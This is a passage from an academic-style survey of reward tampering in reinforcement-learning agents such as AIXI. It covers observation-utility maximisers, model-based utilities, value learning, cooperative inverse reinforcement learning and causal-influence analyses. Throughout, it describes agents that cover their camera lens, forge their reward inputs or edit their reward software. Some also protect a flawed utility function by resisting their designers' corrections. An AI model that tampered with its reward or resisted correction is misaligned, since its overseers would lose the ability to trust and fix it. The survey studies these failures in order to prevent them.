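Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents that aim to maximise expected reward, and that this isn't a human goal. He expects, as Cohen and colleagues later did, that a reward maximiser will alter its surroundings if that brings more reward than useful work does.

Dewey's observation-utility maximiser has no reward signal. Its designers write a function $U$ that scores a complete history of actions and observations, and the agent chooses

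$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}U(a_1o_1\dots a_mo_m)\,w(a_1o_1\dots a_mo_m)$$

This is AIXI's formula with $U$ in place of the sum of rewards.

Replacing the reward with a utility function $U$ is a smaller change than it looks, because designers could already have a reinforcement learner calculate its own reward from its observations, which would make it an observation-utility maximiser. The change still matters because $U$ is part of the rule the agent uses to compare plans. A plan to write a 1 into some memory cell therefore scores no higher for doing so, unless $U$ happens to reward that.

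$U$ can also depend on actions. The designers could give a score of 0 to any history in which the agent covers the lens. But they would have to recognise every such history in advance, and the arm movement that covers a lens in one room may be a harmless wave in another.

If $U$ favours histories in which the camera shows a high number, the agent can still maximise it by holding a sheet of paper with a high number in front of the camera. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker has this kind of utility function, and they argue that it would use the delusion box. Mennen (2012) raises the same objection to a similar proposal in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*. The function's input is still what the agent can see, "rather than what is actually going on outside the agent".

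A more sophisticated $U$ might treat the box as unchanged because the readings rose just after the agent picked up a sheet of paper. To do this in general, it would need to compute from the history what had probably happened in the world.

### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a utility function based on the agent's model of its environment. He uses his own concern for his dogs' happiness as an example. When they are out of sight, he judges whether they are happy from his mental picture of them resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs wouldn't reassure him, because he knows it is a film.

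His agent evaluates a history in two steps. First it finds the program $q$ that best explains the history, by maximising $P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$, where $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability. Then it scores the hidden states of that program. If $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states and $u_q(h,z)$ is its score, the utility of the history is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Suppose the agent's model includes the box, and its utility is the number it believes the box displays. It thinks 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, so its estimate is 0.5. If it looks at the box, the estimate will become 0.2 or 0.8, which still averages 0.5. If it looks instead at a card on which it has written 0.8, the estimate stays at 0.5, because the model includes the card. The agent can't expect to raise its estimate by fooling itself, and doing so loses information that might help it raise the real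 number. This works only if the history includes the agent's actions because, as Hibbard points out, an agent that ignored them couldn't allow for having blocked its own view.

Hibbard gives two examples in which an agent does better by not tampering with its observations. In the first, three switches follow a cycle of seven patterns, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that one of them flips unexpectedly. The agent sees only two of the switches and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It could overwrite both observations, but it would then lose its place in the cycle after the next unexpected flip, so it leaves them alone. In the second, the agent has to predict a signal that takes a new random value every fourth step. An agent that watches the signal averages 0.875, while one that blinds itself averages 0.5.

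Hibbard acknowledges that these examples aren't a general proof. In both, the agent needs accurate observations because the world contains chance. In a deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model could predict everything without looking, and would have no reason to prefer true observations to false ones. The agent also can't affect the hidden states in either example, so the examples show that it keeps observing the world but not what it would do to a world it could change.

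### Finding the box inside the model

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't simply name one of the model's variables. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can program the model themselves and define the utility function in terms of it. If they know nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. In the physical world they know something, so they can provide a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, and have an algorithm search the learned model for a match.

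Hibbard assumes such an algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it would work. In his first example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which fails if the model contains no such variable or more than one. He expects designers to do better in practice, with utility functions like "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise".

The algorithm might also match the description to the wrong part of the model. A good model of the room with the box will include the display, the image at the lens and the stored reading. If the designers specify the display with photographs, the image at the lens may fit them just as well. The description then has two candidate matches, which correspond to the distal and proximal hypotheses. The designers could add that the display is a plastic object that stays where it is when the camera moves, which they couldn't do with rewards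 because AIXI's formula has no place for such a description. But the agent will optimise whatever the algorithm selects, even if the match is wrong.

The match may not last, either. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a utility function of this kind has to depend on the entire history, because the model does. A new observation can change the agent's view of what happened last week, and so the score it gives that week. The designers want the score to change when the agent corrects a mistake about the box.

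A utility function is harder to apply when the agent replaces the concepts used to define it. Many electronic displays light one digit at a time, switching too quickly for people to notice. Suppose the agent starts with a model in which the display shows the whole number at every moment, and later learns one in which only one digit is lit at a time. Nothing in the new model corresponds exactly to "the number on the display now". In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an ontological crisis and suggested a way to translate a utility function from the old model to the new one.

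### Goals that no observation can check

A utility function over hidden states can also refer to things the agent could never find out. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy asks when an agent can learn to pursue a goal whose success it doesn't directly perceive. People often pursue such goals. For example, someone in Dominica who gives money to a malaria charity may never see the person whose life the donation saves.

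Kosoy shows that learning is sometimes impossible even if nothing irreversible can happen. Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button. On one hypothesis, only pressing left does any good, and on the other, only pressing right does. An agent that always presses left gets everything or nothing, depending on which hypothesis is true, while one that alternates gets half either way. The agent sees the same thing under both hypotheses, so no amount of experience will help it do better.

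To avoid this, Kosoy defines a state by what the agent could observe from it. Two situations count as the same state if every way of acting would produce the same observations with the same probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The function must be continuous, and if no experiment could distinguish a state from a coin flip between two others, that state's reward must be the average of theirs.

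Kosoy proves that each of these reward functions corresponds to an experiment, a procedure that is certain to end and whose result has an expected value equal to the reward of the state the agent started in. Conversely, any such experiment with bounded results defines a reward function that meets the conditions. The agent needn't run the experiment all the time, and sometimes it shouldn't. In Kosoy's example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery thrash about and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to look occasionally to learn what the levers do, then keep the shutter closed so that the paperclips it makes aren't ruined.

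Kosoy also bounds how much reward the agent loses by having to learn. The learner in the proof alternates between ordinary work and experiments. The bound requires some further assumptions, including that no mistake is irreversible and that the experiments don't take too long on average.

Defining rewards by observations that any model can predict avoids the problem of changing concepts, but it can't express every goal. If a display and a convincing picture of it would produce the same percepts whatever the agent did, they belong to the same state and must have the same reward. A utility function over a model's hidden states could score them differently, but the agent could then rely only on its prior to judge which of the two worlds it was in.

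The choice of experiment also matters. If the experiment is to remove anything from the lens and then read the display, covering the lens with a sheet of paper no longer helps the agent. But repainting the display might, because the reward is defined as whatever the experiment would show. If the experiment is to ask a person, a state in which that person has learned to give the wrong answer counts as good.

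Kosoy points out a further difficulty with an agent's death. A robot bodyguard might need to step in front of a bullet to save its client. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, all the worlds in which it is dead count as a single state with a single reward, so it can't prefer those in which the client survives. Giving these worlds different rewards would solve this, but those rewards would be unobservable, and the guarantee about learning would no longer apply.

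### General utility functions for AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter believe they are the first to give a rigorous account of AIXI with a general class of utility functions over histories. They did this partly because Cohen and colleagues had argued that AIXI might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose.

They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to within any given margin. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent gets utility $1-1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$, and nothing if it never presses. It gets 0.9 if it presses at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, so whatever step it picks, waiting one more would be better. Discounting prevents this. If each step counts half as much as the one before, all the steps after the twentieth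 together carry less than a millionth of the total weight.

Wyeth and Hutter's computability result applies to the worst-case rule for histories that stop early. If the utility function is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. The estimates rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close they are. The result doesn't provide an agent that anyone could run, and Wyeth and Hutter add that it doesn't directly improve on earlier results about approximating AIXI.

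The designers still have to supply the utility function and, because of the semimeasure loss, decide what a history is worth if it stops. Because the function scores histories, two worlds that produce the same history get the same score. Hibbard's idea can fit into this framework, since an agent's estimate of how things are going in the world is a number that depends on its history. Wyeth and Hutter say their work covers earlier proposals by Hibbard, Mennen and Orseau. But an optimal policy exists whether the function estimates the number on the display or the number at the lens.

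### Would the agent keep its utility function?

Even if the designers write the right utility function, an agent that can edit its own program might replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent agents would resist such changes, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that this depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their model, each action includes a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

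- A *hedonistic* agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have at the time.
- An *ignorant* agent scores them with its present function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent with a text interface. A bug lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility to 1 in all circumstances. Suppose that, measured by its original utility function, the agent would average 0.6 per step if it kept playing properly and 0.1 after the change, because it would have no reason to choose good moves. If each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, a constant utility of 1 adds up to 10. These invented numbers give the following totals from the next step onwards.

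| Agent | Expected value of keeping its function | Expected value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. AIXI is probably closest to the ignorant agent, because its formula assumes that the agent's actions can't alter the agent itself. The realistic agent keeps its utility function.

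Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. They show that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. Hibbard had already proved that an agent will keep its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition. Dropping it matters because an ignorant agent could satisfy it too.

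Their model doesn't let the agent edit its beliefs, but similar reasoning suggests an answer to the question Majha and colleagues left open. An agent that scores the future by what it will then believe has a reason to edit its memory, but one that uses its present beliefs to predict the edit's effect on the world can see that the box would stay the same.

An agent that keeps its utility function can still tamper with the function's inputs. If the chess player's function is the reward it receives, it can keep that function and alter the chess program to report a win every time. Everitt and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rule this out. A realistic agent whose utility function favors high camera readings would keep that function and still cover the lens.

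The theorem also assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. This assumption may fail if people or other machines can inspect its program. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an agent might change its utility function to cooperate or bargain better. For example, a firm might refuse to deal with an agent that would break its promises whenever it benefited from doing so. The agent could then do better by its original utility function if it rewrote itself to value keeping promises.

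Where the theorem does apply, a realistic agent will keep a bad utility function as well as a good one. If the designers discover that the function refers to the lens and not the display, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues note that the same problem can arise for an agent that is supposed to learn its goal. If learning works by replacing the agent's utility function as evidence comes in, its present function gives it a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

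## Can an agent treat reward as evidence about its goal?

An agent that keeps its utility function will pursue the wrong goal if its designers wrote the wrong function. Designers who can't write the right one could instead give the agent many candidates and let it work out from experience which is correct. AIXI collects rewards for their own sake, but this agent would use them as evidence about its goal, much as a student uses the marks on old essays to work out what an examiner wants. The difficulty is to design the agent so that it learns nothing from a reward it has forged, just as a student learns nothing from a mark they wrote themselves.

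### A pool of utility functions

Dewey, who devised the observation-utility maximiser, also proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. LessWrong's *Value learning* describes it as comparable to AIXI. Its designers supply a pool of utility functions and a rule $P(U\mid h)$ that gives each of them a probability for any history $h$. If $h_m$ is a complete history $a_1e_1\dots a_me_m$, the agent chooses

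$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_U P(U\mid h_m)\,U(h_m)\Big]\,w(h_m)$$

The square bracket averages the candidates' scores for the history, weighted by each candidate's probability. The percepts may include rewards, but the formula doesn't add them up.

Suppose the designers want either a swept floor or a repaired machine, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. Doing the wrong job is worth nothing. Sweeping is worth 1 if the designers want it. Repairing the machine is worth only 0.6 if they want that, because the agent is clumsy. If the agent sweeps without asking, it expects a value of 0.5. If it asks first, it will know which job to do, so it expects $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.6=0.8$.

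The agent sees the benefit of asking only because the formula scores each history with the probabilities the agent will have at the end of it. If the formula used the agent's present probabilities, sweeping would be worth 0.5 and repairing 0.3 whatever the designers answered, so the agent would have no reason to ask. *Value learners & wireheading* makes this point about a sandwich-delivery drone, which can behave sensibly only if it evaluates an action with the utility function it will have afterwards.

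Scoring by later beliefs also gives the agent a way to cheat. Suppose the designers type their answer and the agent can reach the keyboard. If $P(U\mid h)$ treats every typed message as proof, the agent can type "sweep" itself and expect a score of 1. It would be manufacturing the history that the update depends on. *Value learners & wireheading* argues that the agent can't cheat by overwriting a stored probability, because the update is an abstract part of the formula, not a physical process.

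Asking honestly and forging the answer affect the agent's beliefs differently on average. If the agent asks, it will become certain half the time that its goal is sweeping and half the time that its goal is repairs, which averages out to the even odds it started with. If it forges the message, it will always become certain that its goal is sweeping. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied how to stop agents manipulating the way they acquire values, and suggested a principle of this kind, the conservation of expected ethics. An agent shouldn't be able to predict which way its own action will shift its beliefs about what is valuable.

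Dewey's formula doesn't guarantee this. It assumes that the designers can state in advance, for every possible history, how strongly that history supports each utility function. Their rule, $P(U\mid h)$, must give no weight to a message the agent typed. The agent can't correct a bad rule from experience, because it never observes which utility function is right. Once the designers fix the rule, the bracket is a single function of the history, so the value learner is an observation-utility maximiser with an elaborate $U$. It is therefore one of the agents that Wyeth and Hutter study, provided this function is continuous.

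### Two beliefs about the same reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a specific rule for learning from rewards and a way to stop the agent exploiting it. Their agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. A principal, who stands for the designers, looks at the state and issues an inner reward equal to the state's true utility, $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent receives an observed reward $r=d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ describes what the agent's sensors do to the inner reward in that state. If the sensors are intact, $d_s$ leaves the inner reward unchanged. In the example of the box, the number on the display is the inner reward, and a sheet of paper over the lens changes $d_s$.

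The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, is an ordinary predictive model. $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of receiving reward $r$ in that state, including any effect of tampering. The second, $C$, is about values. $C(u)$ is the prior probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions that assign value $r$ to state $s$.

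When the agent receives a reward $r$ in state $s$, it drops every candidate that gives $s$ a different value and rescales the others:

$$C(u\mid s,r)=\begin{cases}C(u)/C(r\mid s) & \text{if } u(s)=r\\ 0 & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

The agent then values an action by the utility it expects once it has learned from the reward:

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\Big[\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)\Big]$$

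An agent that maximises this value behaves like a reinforcement learner. After a reward of 1, the only candidates left are those that assign the state a value of 1, so their average is also 1. The same holds for any other reward. The expected utility of an action therefore equals its expected reward, and an agent that can force its sensor to read 1 will do so. Treating reward as evidence has not yet changed the agent's behaviour, because the agent believes whatever its sensors report.

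As a remedy, Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. This means the agent must consider each reward as likely as it would be if rewards accurately reported the state's value. If an action leads to a state where the sensor is broken, the agent may be certain that the next reading will be 1 but doubt that the state is really worth 1, so they don't allow that action.

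### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter give a small chess example. The agent can keep the game level or lose it, and it can also alter its sensor. It considers two utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$. A level game is worth 0 under both, but a loss is worth −1 under $u_1$ and 1 under $u_2$, as it might be if the designers wanted to let a beginner win. The agent gives $u_1$, which is correct, a probability of 2/3.

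| Action | Rewards the agent expects ($B$) | Rewards if the report were honest ($C$) | Allowed? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level, sensor intact | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, sensor intact | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | The same | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | No | 1 |

Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose with its sensor stuck at 1. This reward rules out $u_1$, so the agent becomes convinced that the designers wanted it to lose and that it has done very well. It has steered its beliefs towards the easier goal. With the restriction, it can choose only between 0 and −1/3, so it keeps the game level.

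The general theorem follows in two steps. For any allowed action, $C(r\mid s)$ can stand in for $B(r\mid s)$. It then cancels the $C(r\mid s)$ in the update, and because only the reward $r=u(s)$ leaves $u$ in the running, what remains is $C(u)$:

$$\sum_r C(u\mid s,r)\,B(r\mid s)=\sum_r C(u\mid s,r)\,C(r\mid s)=C(u)$$

So the agent's expected later belief in each utility function equals its present belief, as Armstrong's principle requires. If we put this into the formula for value, the reward disappears:

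$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent now judges each allowed action by how good the resulting state would be under its present beliefs about value. It gains nothing from the reward reading itself, but can still learn from it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look.

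If designers programmed the last formula directly and kept $C(u)$ the same at every step, the agent would never learn. If they updated $C(u)$ between steps, the agent's goal would change each time, and a realistic agent would again have a reason to stop itself learning. Everitt and Hutter's agent avoids this because it aims from the start at utility as judged by its later beliefs. The formula only describes how that agent behaves under the restriction.

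### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem requires at least one allowed action. It also requires $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensors are intact, since otherwise the restriction could forbid honest actions. Everitt and Hutter add a third assumption, that sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with them. They need this because some forms of tampering pass the test. In a level game, for example, a sensor stuck at 0 gives the reading expected under both utility functions. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would also pass in a lost game, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. The theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to cause such faults.

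The method's main attraction is that the designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, but they do have to make the two sets of beliefs agree. One approach is to find a few states in which they know the sensors are intact, and check which rewards the agent's predictive model predicts there. In the chess example, a lost game is enough. If the model predicts −1 with probability 2/3, then $u_1$ must have a prior of 2/3. A level game wouldn't help, because both candidates assign it a reward of 0.

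Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five ordinary situations with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could be intact, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. There were seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go to any state. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent recovered the prior over utility functions accurately from two well-chosen states with intact sensors. Under most settings, it could then enter only states with an intact sensor. The experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it can't show how hard those assumptions would be to meet in a larger world.

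Everitt and Hutter's rule requires an untampered reward to equal the true utility of the state. The box relies on the same generous assumption. If the principal misjudges a state, the agent will learn the misjudgement, because $C$ does not allow for honest mistakes.

The pool of utility functions can also cause trouble if it includes one that values a state by the reward it delivers to the agent. Everitt and Hutter point out that such a function always fits the observed reward, whether or not anyone has tampered with the sensor. It is the proximal hypothesis restated as a claim about what the designers value. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent won't tamper for this reason if no candidate function depends on the state of the sensors, and they suggest that candidates that do might have too little prior weight to matter. To exclude those candidates, the designers would have to specify which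 parts of a state belong to the sensors.

The proof leaves a further gap for AIXI because it covers only one action and one reward, not a whole lifetime. Everitt and Hutter also leave open whether simplicity-based priors like Solomonoff's can supply a $B$ and a $C$ that agree closely enough.

### Learning from a person who knows the reward

An agent can also learn about values from people's behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, it watches someone act and infers which reward function would make those actions sensible. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues raise two problems with this method. First, a robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to want them to have coffee. Second, the method assumes that people act as though nobody were learning from them. Making coffee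 efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, since a good teacher would explain the steps and point out the spare beans.

They therefore describe a game with two players, a human and a robot. At the start, only the human sees the parameter $\theta$ that fixes the reward function. In each round, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. In an example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human has a particular recipe in mind, and both players receive 1 if they prepare it together. Knowing $\theta$ helps the robot earn the shared reward, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the human has a reason to teach it.

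In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

| The human makes | Worth | The robot infers | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
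|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | A preference for staples | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | Near indifference | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, since that earns 0.02 more immediately. But the robot would then infer a general preference for staples and make the wrong batch. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. The robot has to know that the human is teaching to interpret this choice correctly.

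Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid from demonstrations, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach gave better results on every measure than ones that earned the most reward. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be good at the task but not perfect. It could learn nothing from the demonstrations if it expected random behaviour, and too many reward functions predicted the same path when it expected perfection.

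The robot in this game can't gain by tampering with $\theta$, which is fixed before play begins. Covering its camera would only deprive it of information. But everything the robot learns about $\theta$ depends on an assumption about how people's values affect their actions. The game also assumes that the human knows $\theta$, that $\theta$ never changes, and that the human and robot can agree on the best pair of strategies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this last requirement is clearly infeasible because nobody can program the human.

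### Reading a reward function as a clue

Designers often write a reward function that works well in the situations they have in mind and fails elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests Rob on grass and dirt. Rob later comes across lava, which Alice never considered and her reward function doesn't penalise.

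Their central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a particular reward function to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour *in the training environment*. Suppose the reward for a route is a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of grass it crosses. Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$, and the true weights are $w$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average amount of each feature on the routes Rob takes in training when it follows $\tilde w$. Then

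$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}$$

where $\beta$ says how good Rob takes Alice to be at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into probabilities for the true weights. The calculation has to compare $\tilde w$ with every other reward function Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. One amounts to pretending that Alice gave $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour her reward function produces in training.

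No training route crosses lava, so the amount of lava in $\tilde\phi$ is zero. The true weight on lava therefore doesn't affect the calculation, and Rob's belief about that weight stays at its prior. Suppose a direct route over lava scores 10 apart from the lava, while a detour scores 7. A robot that treats Alice's reward function as the true one drives over the lava. If Rob thinks that crossing lava is as likely to be worth 20 as −20, the direct route still has the higher expected score. Rob takes the detour only if it also plans cautiously, so the method combines the inference with risk-averse planning, for example by comparing worst cases, which here are −10 and 7.

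A second test is closer to the problem of the box and the camera. Two of Rob's sensors always agreed in training, and Alice's reward function happens to use one of them. In the new environment, some cells register as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. A robot that takes the reward function literally goes to those cells. Rob recognises that training gave no grounds for preferring either sensor, so it heads for a target on which both agree. AIXI also has evidence that fits both the distal and proximal hypotheses, but it can't respond in this way because its formula requires it to find out which one brings reward.

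For this to work, Alice's reward function must have produced good behaviour in training, and Rob must know which environment she had in mind. If her function went wrong in training, Rob would read her mistakes as preferences. Rob also needs a range of possible true rewards that includes the one she meant. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this range need not match the set of functions she could have written, so Rob can suspect that lava matters even if Alice had no way to include it in her function. But the method starts from a written function, whereas the designers of the box have only a number on a display and AIXI receives only the numbers that come down the wire.

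### Tracing the incentive to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare several of these designs using causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each of the agent's decisions, each reward and each relevant part of the world, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. Even when there is such a path, the agent may not have that incentive, depending on the details.

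They use the diagrams to separate two kinds of reward tampering. An agent tampers with its reward function if it changes the program that computes its reward or corrupts the process by which people update that program. It tampers with the inputs if it feeds the program misleading information about the world. In the camera example, editing the software that reads the image is tampering with the reward function, and holding up a sheet of paper is tampering with the inputs.

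One remedy for the first kind is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in use at time $t$, an ordinary reinforcement learner at time $k$ maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, while this agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$. Suppose the display reads 0.6 and the agent considers editing the software so that every image counts as 1. An ordinary learner expects 1 per step after the edit, but an agent that scores future images with today's software still expects 0.6 and so gains nothing from the edit.

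Everitt and colleagues illustrate the choices with a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function favours rocks at first. It is corrected if the agent passes the user. The agent can also flip the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1 by stepping on special tiles.

| Agent | Optimal behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
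| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes to it | Doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| Learns the intended reward directly | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

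The agent that plans for changes corresponds to the realistic agent in the earlier work on self-modification. It protects its reward function, including the mistake in it. The agent that ignores changes plans as though it would pursue its present goal forever, so it sees no benefit in blocking or causing a correction. This makes it easier to correct but gives it no reason to guard its reward function against accidents. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not future reward functions. The result for the agent that plans for changes also assumes that the current reward function carries no information about how the world will respond to the agent's actions.

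Neither agent has to infer what the user values. The agent that ignores changes relies on the user to correct a wrong function, while the one that plans for changes avoids correction and so needs the right function from the start.

The direct learner in the last row represents designs such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Under similar assumptions, it has no reason to influence the user's data except to make the data more informative about the intended reward. Even that could be unwelcome, since an agent might interrogate people forcefully to find out what they want. The designers also have to specify how the data depend on the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relationship. A formula based on sensible human behaviour may give the wrong answer for data that the agent has corrupted, since those data needn't look like such behaviour.

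Everitt and colleagues describe another design that avoids this difficulty. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent can learn from experience how users update reward functions, so nobody has to specify how those updates relate to values. But the designers have to assume that users would respond the same way in the imagined case, and that the users' choices there would reflect what they want. The agent may also disregard a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy.

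### Why the paper still works

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function still has an incentive to tamper with that function's inputs, just as a realistic agent could keep its utility function and still cover the lens. If the agent puts a sheet marked 1 in front of the camera, the current software will correctly read it as 1. In the diagram, a path still runs from the agent's action to what the camera sees and from there to the reward.

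Everitt and colleagues show this in a version of the grid where the agent sees only four nearby tiles. It can tape fake diamonds to its view, and the reward function counts diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

One of two proposed remedies for tampering is to make the reward function depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of choices reliably completes the task, a function that rewards only that sequence will prevent tampering, but designers who knew the sequence could simply program it.

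The more practical remedy builds on Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's model of the world. The reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input, so the agent gets no reward for a fake diamond that it knows it has taped over its view.

This makes the agent's predictive model a new target for tampering. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is in place as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and a retrained model might represent the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour when used with the second. Everitt and colleagues apply the same technique again, making the agent plan with its current predictive model and ignore later changes to it. The agent then has no incentive to tamper with the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. They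 also have the agent plan with its current reward function, so that under their assumptions it has no incentive for either kind of tampering.

The remedy works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can seek out situations that produce those beliefs. The beliefs must also include what the designers care about. A model trained to predict the agent's observations needs to keep track of the real diamonds only if they might affect what the agent sees later. In the grid they can, because the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake object. Similarly, someone might take the paper off the lens, so a good predictor must keep track of the number on the box behind the paper. If nothing could ever uncover the lens again, the agent could predict the readings without representing the box.

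## What can value learning leave undetermined?

Two things can go wrong when an agent learns its goal from evidence. The evidence may fit several goals equally well, no matter how much the agent gathers. Or the agent may be able to choose what the evidence will show, and so choose its own goal.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a robot watches an expert move around a building with three rooms and tries to infer the expert's reward function. From the hall, the expert can go to the workshop or the kitchen, and both lead only back to the hall. The expert always chooses the workshop. Reward at each step counts half as much as reward at the step before. Here are two reward functions the expert might have.

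| Move | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to workshop | 1 | 1 |
| Workshop to hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 |

Under the second function, going to the kitchen gives a reward of 2, but coming back gives a reward of −4 one step later. The round trip is therefore worth $2+\tfrac12\times(-4)=0$, just as it is under the first function. An expert with either function goes to the workshop, so the robot could watch forever without learning which function the expert has.

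The second function is a potential shaping of the first. To shape a reward function, we give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and set

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

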